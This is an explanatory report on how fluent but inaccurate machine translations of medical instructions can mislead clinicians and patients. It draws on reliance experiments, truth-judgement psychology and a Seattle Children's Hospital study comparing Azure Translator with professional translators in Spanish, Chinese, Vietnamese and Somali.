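# How fluent AI output misleads clinicians and patients about its reliability in medical communication

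## Fluency, accuracy and reliance in translated medical instructions

AI systems now translate written instructions for patients, draft replies to their messages and answer their medical questions. The text usually reads well, whether or not it is correct. The problem is clearest in translation, because the sender often cannot read the translated text. Discharge instructions are the written directions on medicines, self-care, warning signs and follow-up that a patient takes home. In one sheet from Seattle Children's Hospital, staff reminded parents to check the position of a child's nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose into the stomach, before each feeding. In one translation, this became an instruction to make sure "the test tube is in the right place".

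*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared software with professional translators on sheets the hospital had already issued. The paper lists the test tube among its example errors, but gives it only in English and doesn't identify the language of the translation or whether the software or a professional made the error. The error got the worst severity score, "harms patient", which is a reviewer's judgement of the text. The study did not follow any patients.

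Only a reader who had both texts and knew both languages could have been sure of the mistake. The clinician who wrote the English knew which tube it was about but could not read the translation. A parent could read the translation, but would have found a grammatical sentence about a tube and a feeding. Someone who had fed the child this way for months might have guessed the mistake, while someone doing it for the first time might have taken "test tube" for the hospital's name for the tube.

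### Two separate qualities

Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text reads. Adequacy is how completely and correctly a translation carries over the content of the original, or source text. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues trace the pair of terms to a 1993 evaluation in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025). Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) that the two qualities call for different evidence. A reader can judge fluency from the translation alone but also needs the source text to judge adequacy. For the human ratings in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), annotators saw only the translation when they rated fluency, and saw the source as well when they rated adequacy.

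A translation can be fluent, accurate, both, or neither. Suppose the source text is "Take one tablet twice a day with food", and let English stand in for the target language.

| Translation | Fluent | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet two times a day, with a meal. | Yes | Yes |
| Tablet one you take, in day two times, food together. | No | Yes |
| Take two tablets once a day with food. | Yes | No |
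| Tablets the food two once of take day. | No | No |

The second sentence is clumsy but gives the right dose, and the clumsiness is at least a warning to read carefully. The third has nearly the same words as the source and the same daily total, but it doubles the single dose, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, call such translations "misleading". They counted 434 among 43,911 machine-translated segments from a 2016 translation competition, or about 1%.

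A translation's adequacy depends on what it adds as well as what it loses. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. A translation that specifies which man has added information the author never gave, even if it reads better as a result.

### Why the wrong words come out smoothly

A translation model writes its output one word at a time (strictly, one word or fragment). At each position it assigns a probability to every candidate, given the source text and the words it has already written. The score of a whole sentence, as Obeysekara and Jayatilleke set it out in *Fact over Fiction* (2026), is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

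log P(H | S) = Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, S)

Here S is the source, H is the translation, and hₜ is the t-th word of H. The software searches for a high-scoring sentence and prints it.

A model can produce "test tube" in this way while working normally. Once it has written the equivalent of "always check to make sure the", the grammar of the target language requires a noun, and the source makes a noun for some sort of tube likely. If the training text contained many mentions of test tubes and hardly any of nasogastric tubes, the model can choose the more common term. (Martos and colleagues print "nasogastric" in square brackets, so the original may have had only an abbreviation, which would have given a human or machine translator less information.) The wrong noun lowers only one term of the sum, because the next words, "is in the right place", are about as likely after "test tube" as after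 any other tube. An ungrammatical word would also have lowered the terms for neighbouring words. The procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the original.

So the score depends on both fluency and adequacy, but a model learns the two from different material. Text in the target language is enough for fluency. Yao recounts in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026) that in 2006 Google made its translations more natural with language models that captured how often words and short phrases occur across trillions of words of text, none of which needed a translation beside it. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015) tested the idea on neural systems by looking at new words the systems had assembled from fragments. A native speaker judged a larger share of those words natural when the systems had been trained with extra target-language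 text.

Adequacy depends on paired text, in which each sentence appears with its translation, because the pairs link particular English terms to particular terms in another language. Such text is scarce. *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* (Caswell and Bapna, 2022) describes a model that Google trained on single-language text in 1,138 languages and on paired text in only 112. For the rest, the model learned by filling in passages that the engineers had deleted, which is mainly practice in writing the language. It could still translate many of these languages by applying what it had learned from the languages with pairs, so pairs are not always necessary. But Caswell and Bapna warned that quality lagged far behind that of better-supplied languages. Languages in this position are called low-resource because they have little digital text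 to train on, however many people speak them.

When the source text gives a translation model only a weak signal, the model relies mainly on what it learned about the target language. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, who work on translation from Sinhala, describe a model that writes a high-probability English sentence while effectively ignoring the Sinhala. Unfamiliar subject matter can have a similar effect. In *Domain Robustness* (2019), 35% of neural translations of text from outside the training domain were fluent but inadequate, against 4% for older statistical systems, whose failures were easier to see. Newer models show the same pattern. *ELR-1000* (2025), a test on endangered languages of India, found fluency scores above adequacy scores for nearly every model and language. In one recipe, Google's Gemini translated star fruit and fish as bamboo shoot and fish, which is also a plausible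 dish.

These last examples are translations into English, the language in which models have the most text to imitate. American hospitals mostly translate discharge instructions from English into other languages. When the target language has little text of any kind, the output can be clumsy as well as wrong, and the Seattle translators rated the software's Somali low on both fluency and accuracy. Fluent errors are a greater concern in languages that models write well.

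### Neural translation models and large language models

Two kinds of software do this work. A neural translation model, such as the default engine of Microsoft's Azure Translator, is a neural network trained specifically to translate. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general text generator that can also translate. Both choose words in the way just described.

The Seattle hospital picked a neural translation model partly because its informatics leaders feared that a large language model would hallucinate, or write content with no basis in the source. The fear is reasonable, but neural translation models also hallucinate, and Obeysekara and Jayatilleke set out to detect when they do. The two kinds of product are also merging. Microsoft (2026) now lets Azure Translator customers switch from the neural model to a large language model such as GPT-5.4. *Omnilingual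 MT* (2026) starts from a large language model and specializes it for translation, covering more than 1,600 languages.

For now, the choice of translation system matters most in low-resource languages. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services and five large language models on pandemic-related sentences, many of them medical. In widely written languages, every system produced usable text. In the low-resource group, the language models were rarely the best option, and only Khmer and Lingala had a fully usable system for translation from English. "Usable" here means passing thresholds on two automatic scores of overlap with a human translation, which is a rough measure. Several of the language models were small, cheap versions, so stronger ones may do better.

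### What each person can check

A clinician can check whether the source text gives the right dose and includes the follow-up date, but one who does not know the target language can check almost nothing in the translation, not even whether it is fluent. Back-translation and quality estimation provide indirect evidence. In back-translation, a machine translates the output back into English so that the clinician can compare it with the original. Quality estimation software scores a translation without a human translation for comparison. Both methods produce machine output, which has errors of its own.

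Patients can judge whether a translation is fluent and notice an instruction that makes no sense. Martos and colleagues also report an example of this, in which "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". But a patient who reads no English cannot check whether the translation matches the English, and one who reads some can check only in part.

A bilingual reviewer can compare the two texts, and is the only one of the three who can judge adequacy directly. But a reviewer who sees that the meaning has changed may not know whether the change matters. The Seattle translators could mark an error "unsure of clinical impact", and pediatricians then rescored it.

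### Reliance, with 100 sentences

A clinician with a machine translation must decide whether to use it. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied this decision with English speakers who could not read the Spanish text, using terms from research on human reliance on AI. Appropriate reliance means using correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

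Suppose software translates 100 sentences, 92 correctly and 8 incorrectly, and the clinician cannot tell which are wrong. The clinician could give the patient all of the sentences, none of them, or only those that pass a check. The results of the third policy depend on the share of wrong sentences the check stops (the hit rate) and the share of correct sentences it stops by mistake (the false-alarm rate).

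Realistic rates are available from Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They ran quality estimation software on 28 sentences from emergency department instructions, which Google Translate had put into Chinese. Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Holding back every sentence below the software's top label would have stopped 9 of the 13 inadequate ones, a hit rate of 69%, and 5 of the 15 adequate ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. The sample is small, and the researchers favoured error-prone sentences, so the rates serve only as an illustration. Applied to the 100 sentences and rounded, they give this:

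| Policy | Right, handed over | Wrong, handed over (over-reliance) | Right, withheld (under-reliance) | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over all | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over none | 0 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| Hand over those that pass | 61 | 2 | 31 | 6 |

If every mistake counts the same, handing over everything is better than using the check, because it leads to 92 correct decisions rather than 67. The case for checking depends on the two mistakes doing different amounts of harm. Suppose withholding a right sentence does one unit of harm and giving the patient a wrong one does k units. The total harm is then 8k for handing over everything, 92 for handing over nothing, and 2k + 31 for using the check. The check does the least harm when k is between about 5 and 30. Below that range it is better to hand over everything, and above it nothing.

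Real errors do not all share one k, which would be very different for a wrong dose and a wrong parking direction. Patients also receive whole sheets of instructions. If errors occurred independently in 8% of sentences, a 12-sentence sheet would have a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.92¹²).

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is in an output and how often such outputs are right. A clinician who feels 92% sure of every one of the 100 sentences is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 8 are wrong. Of the 63 sentences that pass the check, 61 are right, so confidence in them should rise to 97%. Of the 37 it flags, 31 are right, so confidence in those should fall only to 84%.

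Mehandru et al. and Ki et al. both include confidence in their scoring. At full confidence (5 out of 5), a correct decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, while a wrong decision at the lowest confidence scores −0.2. The average of these scores, called confidence-weighted accuracy, penalizes confident errors most heavily. It also gives less credit for correct decisions made with low confidence, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.

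When the check withholds the 31 correct sentences, the patient is left with the English. A bilingual reviewer could review just the 37 stopped sentences instead of all 100, but the 2 wrong ones that passed would still go out. Finding a reviewer also takes time. A professional translation can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, Martos and colleagues report, but more commonly takes several days, and by then the patient has gone home.

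The same authors cite research that links limited English to worse comprehension, worse adherence to treatment and more frequent serious safety events. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which adult patients facing a language barrier had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department. The gap was smaller for patients with access to verified interpretation. These are associations with the language barrier as a whole, spoken and written, so they don't show how much harm one untranslated sheet causes, but they make it unlikely that the harm is zero.

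## How lay readers react to fluent errors and clumsy ones

A patient who takes home a machine translation often has little besides its wording to judge it by. Two experiments tested how ordinary readers respond to clumsy wording and to wording that is fluent but wrong. Neither used patients or medical text, so the findings may not carry over fully to discharge instructions.

### A pilot survey in 2018

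When Martindale and Carpuat ran their survey, they knew of no earlier work that had measured users' trust in machine translation. They expected misleading translations, which are fluent but inadequate, to damage trust more than clumsy ones. The idea came from a face-recognition experiment in which people lost more trust in a system after accepting a wrong suggestion from it than after rejecting one. Someone who believes a fluent translation and later learns it was wrong has also accepted a wrong suggestion.

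The analysis covered 89 adults in the United States. Each read five machine translations of news passages and, after each one, rated their trust in that translation and in the system as a whole. They then saw a human translation of the passage and said whether their views had changed. The first three translations and the fifth were good for everyone. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a misleading one.

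Trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, a drop of almost 0.9 standard deviations, but recovered as soon as readers saw another good translation. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21 on average, and the change did not differ significantly from the control group's. With 28 readers who varied a lot, the true change could plausibly be anything from a drop of 0.8 to a rise of 0.4. Trust in the misleading passage barely changed even after readers saw the correct human translation, rising from 3.00 to 3.11.

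This was the reverse of the prediction, but the comparison was uneven. The clumsy passage was so garbled that half of the readers who had understood all the other passages got its comprehension question wrong, and annotators had also rated its adequacy fairly low. Readers may have been reacting to a text they could not follow. In the misleading group, the survey checked that readers had taken in the false meaning, but not whether the human translation had made them realize it was false. With nothing at stake, some may not have compared the two passages at all. The survey also used only one example of each kind of error. The pilot does show that readers marked down bad English at once, and that seeing a correct version was not enough to make them mark down a bad translation.

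### The museum study

Xiao and colleagues, including both pilot authors, ran a larger experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed responses from 452 visitors. Visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message about a place she had been, with an English translation. They judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs matched the message, and rated their confidence. Then they learned whether they had chosen the right photograph.

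The translations in the first and last rounds were correct, and those in the second and third had errors. Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error, assigned at random. An error had "impact" if it pointed to the wrong photograph.

| Kind of error | What the Spanish means | Translation shown | Right photograph | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, no impact | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree | I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol. | Speakers in a tree | Screens and microphones on a wall |
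| Adequacy, no impact | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses. | A globe of screens showing women in glasses | A video of one person talking |
| Adequacy, with impact | There were several small screens | There were several girls in glasses. | Several framed screens | An audience watching a girl in glasses |

The last two rows have the same mistranslation (*chicas* can mean "small" or "girls"). It is harmless when the correct photograph happens to include women in glasses, but misleads the reader when it doesn't.

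The results depended on how much Spanish the visitors said they knew. In the table below, a group "noticed" an error if it rated translations with that error significantly worse than correct ones.

| Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misled by errors with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

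The middle group, by far the largest, spotted clumsy English and missed false meanings, which matches the 2018 result. The visitors with no Spanish did not mark down even words like "aol". This is harder to explain, because English speakers had caught such errors without any Spanish when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. Perhaps people who know nothing of a language feel unqualified to criticize a translation from it, or the group may have been too small, with about 20 people for each kind of error. The results for fluent Spanish speakers need the same caution, since there were only about a dozen for each kind.

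In the study's statistical model, an adequacy error with impact cut the odds of choosing the right photograph to about a ninth of what they would otherwise have been, but it did not lower confidence. Visitors with little or no Spanish were therefore over-relying on the translation, and their confidence was poorly calibrated.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations because they had no way of assessing them, not because they were confident in them. Two findings fit this conclusion. People who knew less Spanish were less confident overall, and visitors who had met errors with impact were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but comparing did not help those who knew little Spanish. The evidence on method is thin, though, since it comes from one question with three possible answers at the end of the task.

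Visitors' willingness to use the tool again, rated from 1 to 5, also varied with the type of error they saw. It averaged 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after adequacy errors with impact and 3.00 after adequacy errors without impact. The researchers report that the first two averages were each significantly lower than the third, and they take this as a sign that feeling the consequences of an error makes people reconsider. The direction is plausible, but the differences are very small, and each average had a standard error of about 0.20. The study also had no error-free group for comparison.

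The design improves on the pilot. Visitors had to act on the translation as well as rate it, and they found out when it had misled them. Each kind of error had four example sentences. The researchers also separated the error from its consequence, which the pilot could not do. Their classification of errors was less clear. "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" counts as a fluency error, but the Spanish describes someone who looked at a stringed instrument, so the meaning has changed too. "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" counts as an adequacy error, although it is very nearly right.

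The museum study confirms the earlier result for readers who know some of the source language, with one exception. When an adequacy error led visitors to answer incorrectly, it put them off the tool about as much as clumsy English did. Martindale and Carpuat had argued that adequacy should affect trust only if the reader later learns that the translation was wrong. Telling readers "incorrect" seems to make this clearer than giving them a second translation to read.

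### Does easy text seem truer?

Many psychology experiments suggest that people judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, which is a common explanation for why readers trust smooth wording. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". The term describes the reader's experience, whereas fluency in translation describes the text.

In an early test, described in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. Students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. If so, good grammar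 should make a translation seem truer too.

Later work gives less support to such a broad rule. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, distinguished ease of seeing from ease of understanding. On a six-point truth scale, high-contrast statements averaged 4.36 and low-contrast ones 4.26. Repeating content had a larger effect. Trivia that people had already encountered in different words averaged 4.52, and new trivia averaged 4.09. The effect of colour contrast may not be real. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found none in two online studies, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster.

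Experiments on wording seem closer to translation than experiments on colour, but one wording effect also looks doubtful. An earlier study found that trivia seemed truer in concrete words than in abstract ones. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons tried to replicate this finding with large samples in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*. In a thesis on such effects, Henderson concluded that there was "considerable cause to doubt" that this one exists, and reason to be sceptical of others that depend on subtle changes.

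The effect of repetition has held up much better. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repeated statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for inflated results in small studies. Repeated statements may seem truer because they are easier to read, but the paper also describes a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory and readers take that coherence, rather than the ease, as a sign of truth. The result does not directly apply to a patient reading the sentences of a discharge sheet for the first time.

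None of these experiments varied a text's grammar or translation quality, so they support conclusions about either only by analogy. A well-formed sentence is easier to understand than a garbled one, and that difference is closer to the kind of ease that had the larger effect.

Readers may also punish clumsy text simply because mistakes make the source look careless or incompetent. Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, asked 100 people in Britain to rate short texts about multiple sclerosis, laid out as posts on a health forum. Two misspelled words lowered trustworthiness by 5.9 points out of 100, and five lowered it by 13.5. Differences in content produced a gap of about 29 points between the most and least trusted posts. The researchers had chosen misspellings that stayed easy to understand,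 such as "pisitive", so reading difficulty probably explains little of the penalty. When 30 more people did the task and explained their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only a fifth mentioned what they already knew about the subject. These readers had a single text and nothing to compare it with, as patients usually do when they read an AI-written medical answer.

On this account, smooth wording can mislead readers just by lacking the flaws that would have made them suspicious of a false instruction. It doesn't also have to make the instruction more believable. The account is enough to explain the 2018 and museum results, and it relies on less disputed evidence.

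Evidence is mixed on whether clumsy text also makes people read more carefully and catch more errors. The best-known evidence that it does involves asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer without noticing that it should be Noah. *Is less readable liked better?* describes an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which more people noticed when the question was in a hard-to-read font. But *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists several studies that failed to find or replicate benefits from hard-to-read text. So clumsy wording can make readers distrust a translation without helping them find its errors.

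### From museum visitors to patients

The closest medical test used a booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, recruited adults in London who preferred to get medical information in Bengali or Sylheti and could read Bengali. Each was randomly assigned a professional translation or one from Google Translate. An independent, blinded assessment found 11 critical errors in the machine version and 1 in the professional one. The machine version turned a statement that the medicine would help to kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

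Readers of the two versions did not differ significantly in how clear they found the language, how confident they were of explaining myeloma to a relative, or how much they understood. Comprehension was very poor in both groups. The main measure was whether readers understood that the treatment could prolong life but not cure the disease. Of the 61 people who read the machine version, 10 understood this, as did 9 of the 60 who read the professional one. Fewer than half of each group correctly answered a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure myeloma completely.

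The similar clarity ratings suggest that the errors did not stand out, though nobody asked the readers to look for any. The comprehension result is weaker evidence, because comprehension was already so low that the errors could hardly have lowered it. The machine version also lost marks in an assessment that covered grammar as well as accuracy, so the study did not test fluent errors alone. The participants were healthy volunteers who imagined that they were helping a friend or relative who had the disease.

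Real patients have more at stake, and that could make them more careful. A parent about to use a feeding tube has better reason to read closely than a museum visitor looking for a lost item. But close reading does not reveal a wrong dose in a sentence that makes sense, and the museum visitors who tried to compare the two texts got little from the effort unless they knew Spanish well. Many patients who know some English are in much the same position as the 353 visitors who knew some Spanish. (Physicians deciding whether to hand over a translation have the opposite problem.)

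The museum's fluent Spanish speakers could ignore the translation and read the original, and some patients can ask a relative to read the original for them. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* reports interviews with 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers, of whom 14 used machine translation and 10 often turned to their children or other family members. One parent read in a translation that something very serious was wrong with their son's liver, then looked for more information and found that the translation was wrong.

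In that case the parent had a reason to check because the translation was alarming, but an error that makes a warning sign sound harmless gives the reader no reason to check. Museum visitors also learned within seconds that they had chosen the wrong photograph, and they held errors of meaning against the tool only after learning this. A patient who follows a wrong instruction at home may never find out that the mistake came from the translation.

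## Discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital in four languages

The number of mistakes in a family's translated discharge instructions depends heavily on the language. Martos and colleagues studied 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the hospital's most common languages after English. Other professional translators then scored the translations without knowing which came from the software.

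The hospital wanted to try software because professional translations took so long. Casey Lion, the study's senior author, told Catherman (2024) in *Seattle Children’s Hospital may soon pilot AI language translation* that families had "already gotten through the scariest, most critical period" by the time the translations arrived by mail.

Most earlier studies had tested software on standard texts already edited for clarity. The Seattle researchers wanted instructions as clinicians issue them, which are often harder to read and therefore to translate.

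### Why the hospital chose a neural translation model

The hospital considered two Microsoft products, the neural model in Azure AI Translator and a large language model from Azure OpenAI. Its language services team compared them on two sets of instructions per language and preferred the neural model. Its informatics leaders strongly preferred it too, because they feared hallucinations.

The research that Martos and colleagues cite for this fear gives it mixed support. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, mainly studied neural translation models, the kind the hospital thought safer. They ran an open-source family of these models on 32 languages paired with English and searched the output for text that was detached from the source or kept repeating itself. In high-resource languages, at most 0.025% of translations were hallucinations.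 In low-resource languages, the average was between 11% and 15%, depending on the size of the model, but a few languages with very high rates raised the average, and the median was below 3%. Hallucinations were also more common in translations out of English, the direction a hospital needs. For the smallest of the three main models, the rate was 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into it. Hallucinations were not consistently more common in medical text.

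The same search would not work on ChatGPT because it required access to the model's internals. In a smaller test, Guerreiro and colleagues added misspellings and other small faults to the source sentences. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, hallucinated less than the main neural models in low-resource languages and more in medium-resource ones. Some of its failures would have been obvious to any clinician, such as a reply in English saying that the sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese.

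*How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) supports the hospital's choice more directly because it compares GPT models with Microsoft's translator. The GPT translations consistently contained more words with no counterpart in the source. These words may be inventions, but they can also come from free paraphrase. Both papers cover models from early 2023, which are now several generations old.

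The hospital also tried to adapt the neural model to its own vocabulary by training it on professionally translated patient education documents: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a blind comparison using two sets of instructions per language, bilingual staff found the adapted model better than the standard one only in Vietnamese, so the study used the adapted model for Vietnamese and the standard model for the other languages. Microsoft did not offer the extra training for Somali, the language in which the model probably needed it most. (An answer on the company's help forum, *Somali availability in Custom Translator*, confirms that Somali was available for ordinary translation but not for customization.)

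### The sample and the scales

The researchers went through the hospital's instructions in order, skipping repeated diagnoses, until they had enough text. The 34 sheets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Twenty-two came from medical services, mostly general pediatrics, and 12 from surgery. Twenty-seven sheets consisted entirely of template text. The researchers left out prefilled parts such as the times of follow-up visits, so the results do not cover errors there. Since all the sheets came from one children's hospital, error rates could differ for adult patients or for hospitals whose clinicians write differently.

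The researchers divided the sheets at natural breaks into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two translators practised together on six sets of instructions, resolved their disagreements, and then scored about half of the sections each. The same person always scored both the software's and the professional's version of a sheet, though not consecutively, so a scorer's strictness applied to both. Different people scored Chinese and Vietnamese, so a gap between those languages may partly reflect the scorers.

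Each section got four scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), on scales that Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, had also used. Fluency covered clarity, flow, vocabulary and grammar. Adequacy covered accuracy, completeness and suitability for the context. "Meaning" was a separate score for whether the substance of the original survived, including its connotations, although in the usual two-way division this would be part of adequacy. The fourth scale was the severity of errors, or how much the scorer expected them to affect care. These are the paper's examples:

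| Score | Level | Instruction in English | What happened in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms patient | Take rescue and controller medicines in the "yellow zone" | The instruction disappeared |
| 1 | Harms patient | Check the position of the nasogastric tube | It became a test tube |
| 2 | Impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | "Sensation" became "poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping on the leg where the catheter went in | "Limping" became unintelligible |
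| 4 | Unclear effect | Call about lethargy | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | Call the orthopedic resident on call | "On call" disappeared |

Martos and colleagues counted a section as having a clinically impactful error if it scored 1, 2 or 3. This broad category includes both a missing medicine instruction and a garbled word in a list of reasons to phone. The study followed no patients, so the scores are predictions of clinical impact.

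### Near parity in Spanish, large gaps elsewhere

Each cell below gives the software's average score first and the professionals' second.

| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 / 4.20 | 4.61 / 4.70 | 4.46 / 4.54 | 4.66 / 4.69 |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 / 3.70 | 3.82 / 4.36 | 3.45 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.42 |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.02 / 3.91 | 4.23 / 4.72 | 3.31 / 4.26 | 3.45 / 4.35 |
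| Somali | 2.08 / 3.79 | 2.59 / 4.45 | 2.31 / 4.28 | 2.43 / 4.47 |

The researchers tested whether the software was "noninferior", meaning not worse than the professionals by more than a set margin. They and the language services team chose a margin of 0.2 points beforehand. For each difference in averages, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data. The software passed if the whole interval lay below 0.2. If the interval reached 0.2, they took this as evidence that the software was inferior.

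In Spanish, the software passed on adequacy (interval −0.02 to 0.19) and severity (−0.09 to 0.14) but clearly failed on fluency (0.23 to 0.53). Meaning was borderline. The difference was 0.08, the same as for adequacy, but the interval ended at 0.20 instead of 0.19, so the paper's discussion describes the Spanish as inferior in meaning. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval (−0.04 to 0.20) also includes no difference, and the result is better read as inconclusive. In the other three languages, the software failed on every scale, with every interval starting at 0.34 or higher.

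A margin on an average is not well suited to rare but serious errors. The average falls by 0.2 whether one section in five loses a single point or one in twenty drops from 5, "no effect", to 1, "harms patient", but a hospital would not regard the two as equal. Even a difference of 0.14, the top of the Spanish severity interval, could result from about five such drops from 5 to 1 in 148 sections.

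Counting the affected sections avoids some of this problem, but it does not distinguish the worst errors from the mildest ones above the threshold.

| Language | Sections affected, software | Sections affected, professional | Sheets affected, software | Sheets affected, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
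| Simplified Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

The professional translations were worse than one might expect. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets contained at least one error that the scorer thought would delay care or do something worse. Professional translation may be riskier than hospitals assume, or the scorers may have set a low bar for "delays care"; it is unclear from the data which is true. Either way, the same scorers found far more errors in the software's Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali translations.

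### From sections to whole sheets

The calculation used earlier for a 12-sentence sheet also connects these section rates with the sheet rates. The average sheet had 148 ÷ 34, or about 4.35, sections. In the software's Chinese, 52% of sections had a clinically impactful error and 48% did not. If errors hit each section independently, a sheet of average length would escape altogether with probability

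0.48^4.35 ≈ 0.04

and about 96% of the sheets would have at least one affected section. The scorers found 88%. In numbers of sheets, the calculation predicts one or two clean ones out of 34, and there were four.

One reason for the gap is that errors cluster. If the software mistranslates the name of a device, it is likely to do so each time the device is mentioned, and a sheet about tube feeding refers to the tube often. The errors are then concentrated in a few sheets, while others have none.

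Unequal length has the same effect. If one Chinese sheet has a single section and another has eight, the short one has a 48% chance of being clean and the long one a 0.3% chance, an average of 24%. If both had four and a half sections, each would have only a 4% chance. A few very short sheets therefore raise the number of clean ones well above the number expected from the average length. The shortest Seattle sheet had 76 words, enough for one or two sections, while the longest must have had about 15 sections or more.

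Both effects make the prediction too high, and it is too high for all eight sets of translations. For the software's Spanish translations, the predicted share of affected sheets is close to the observed share (26% and 24%). The professional Spanish translations had the same number of affected sections, and so the same predicted rate, but only 12% of their sheets were affected. The professionals' ten affected sections were in four sheets, while the software's ten were in eight. On these figures, twice as many Spanish-speaking families would get a sheet with an impactful error from the software as from the professionals, even though the section rates are identical. With so few sheets, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.22). The study was designed to compare sections and was not large enough to determine whether the rates for whole sheets differ.

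The number of sheets with clinically impactful errors also indicates how much work human checking would involve. Lion told Catherman that human translators would double-check the software's output when the hospital first tried it with patients, and US rules require human review when accuracy is essential. A reviewer would have found no clinically impactful errors in 26 of the 34 Spanish sheets, four of the Chinese sheets and one of the Somali sheets.

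### Did clumsy wording give the errors away?

On average, fluency tracked accuracy to some extent. The software's Spanish translations were the most fluent and had the fewest impactful errors, while its Somali translations were the least fluent and had the most. A Somali-speaking parent would have had good reason to distrust almost any of the Somali sheets from the wording alone. Jessica Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, also reports nonsensical phrases and invented words in Somali from ChatGPT and Google Translate.

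The scorers rated the software's Spanish 0.38 points below the professionals' for fluency but found impactful errors in the same number of sections. A reader who marks down awkward wording, as readers did in the 2018 pilot and most visitors did at the museum, would trust the software's Spanish less than its error rate justified.

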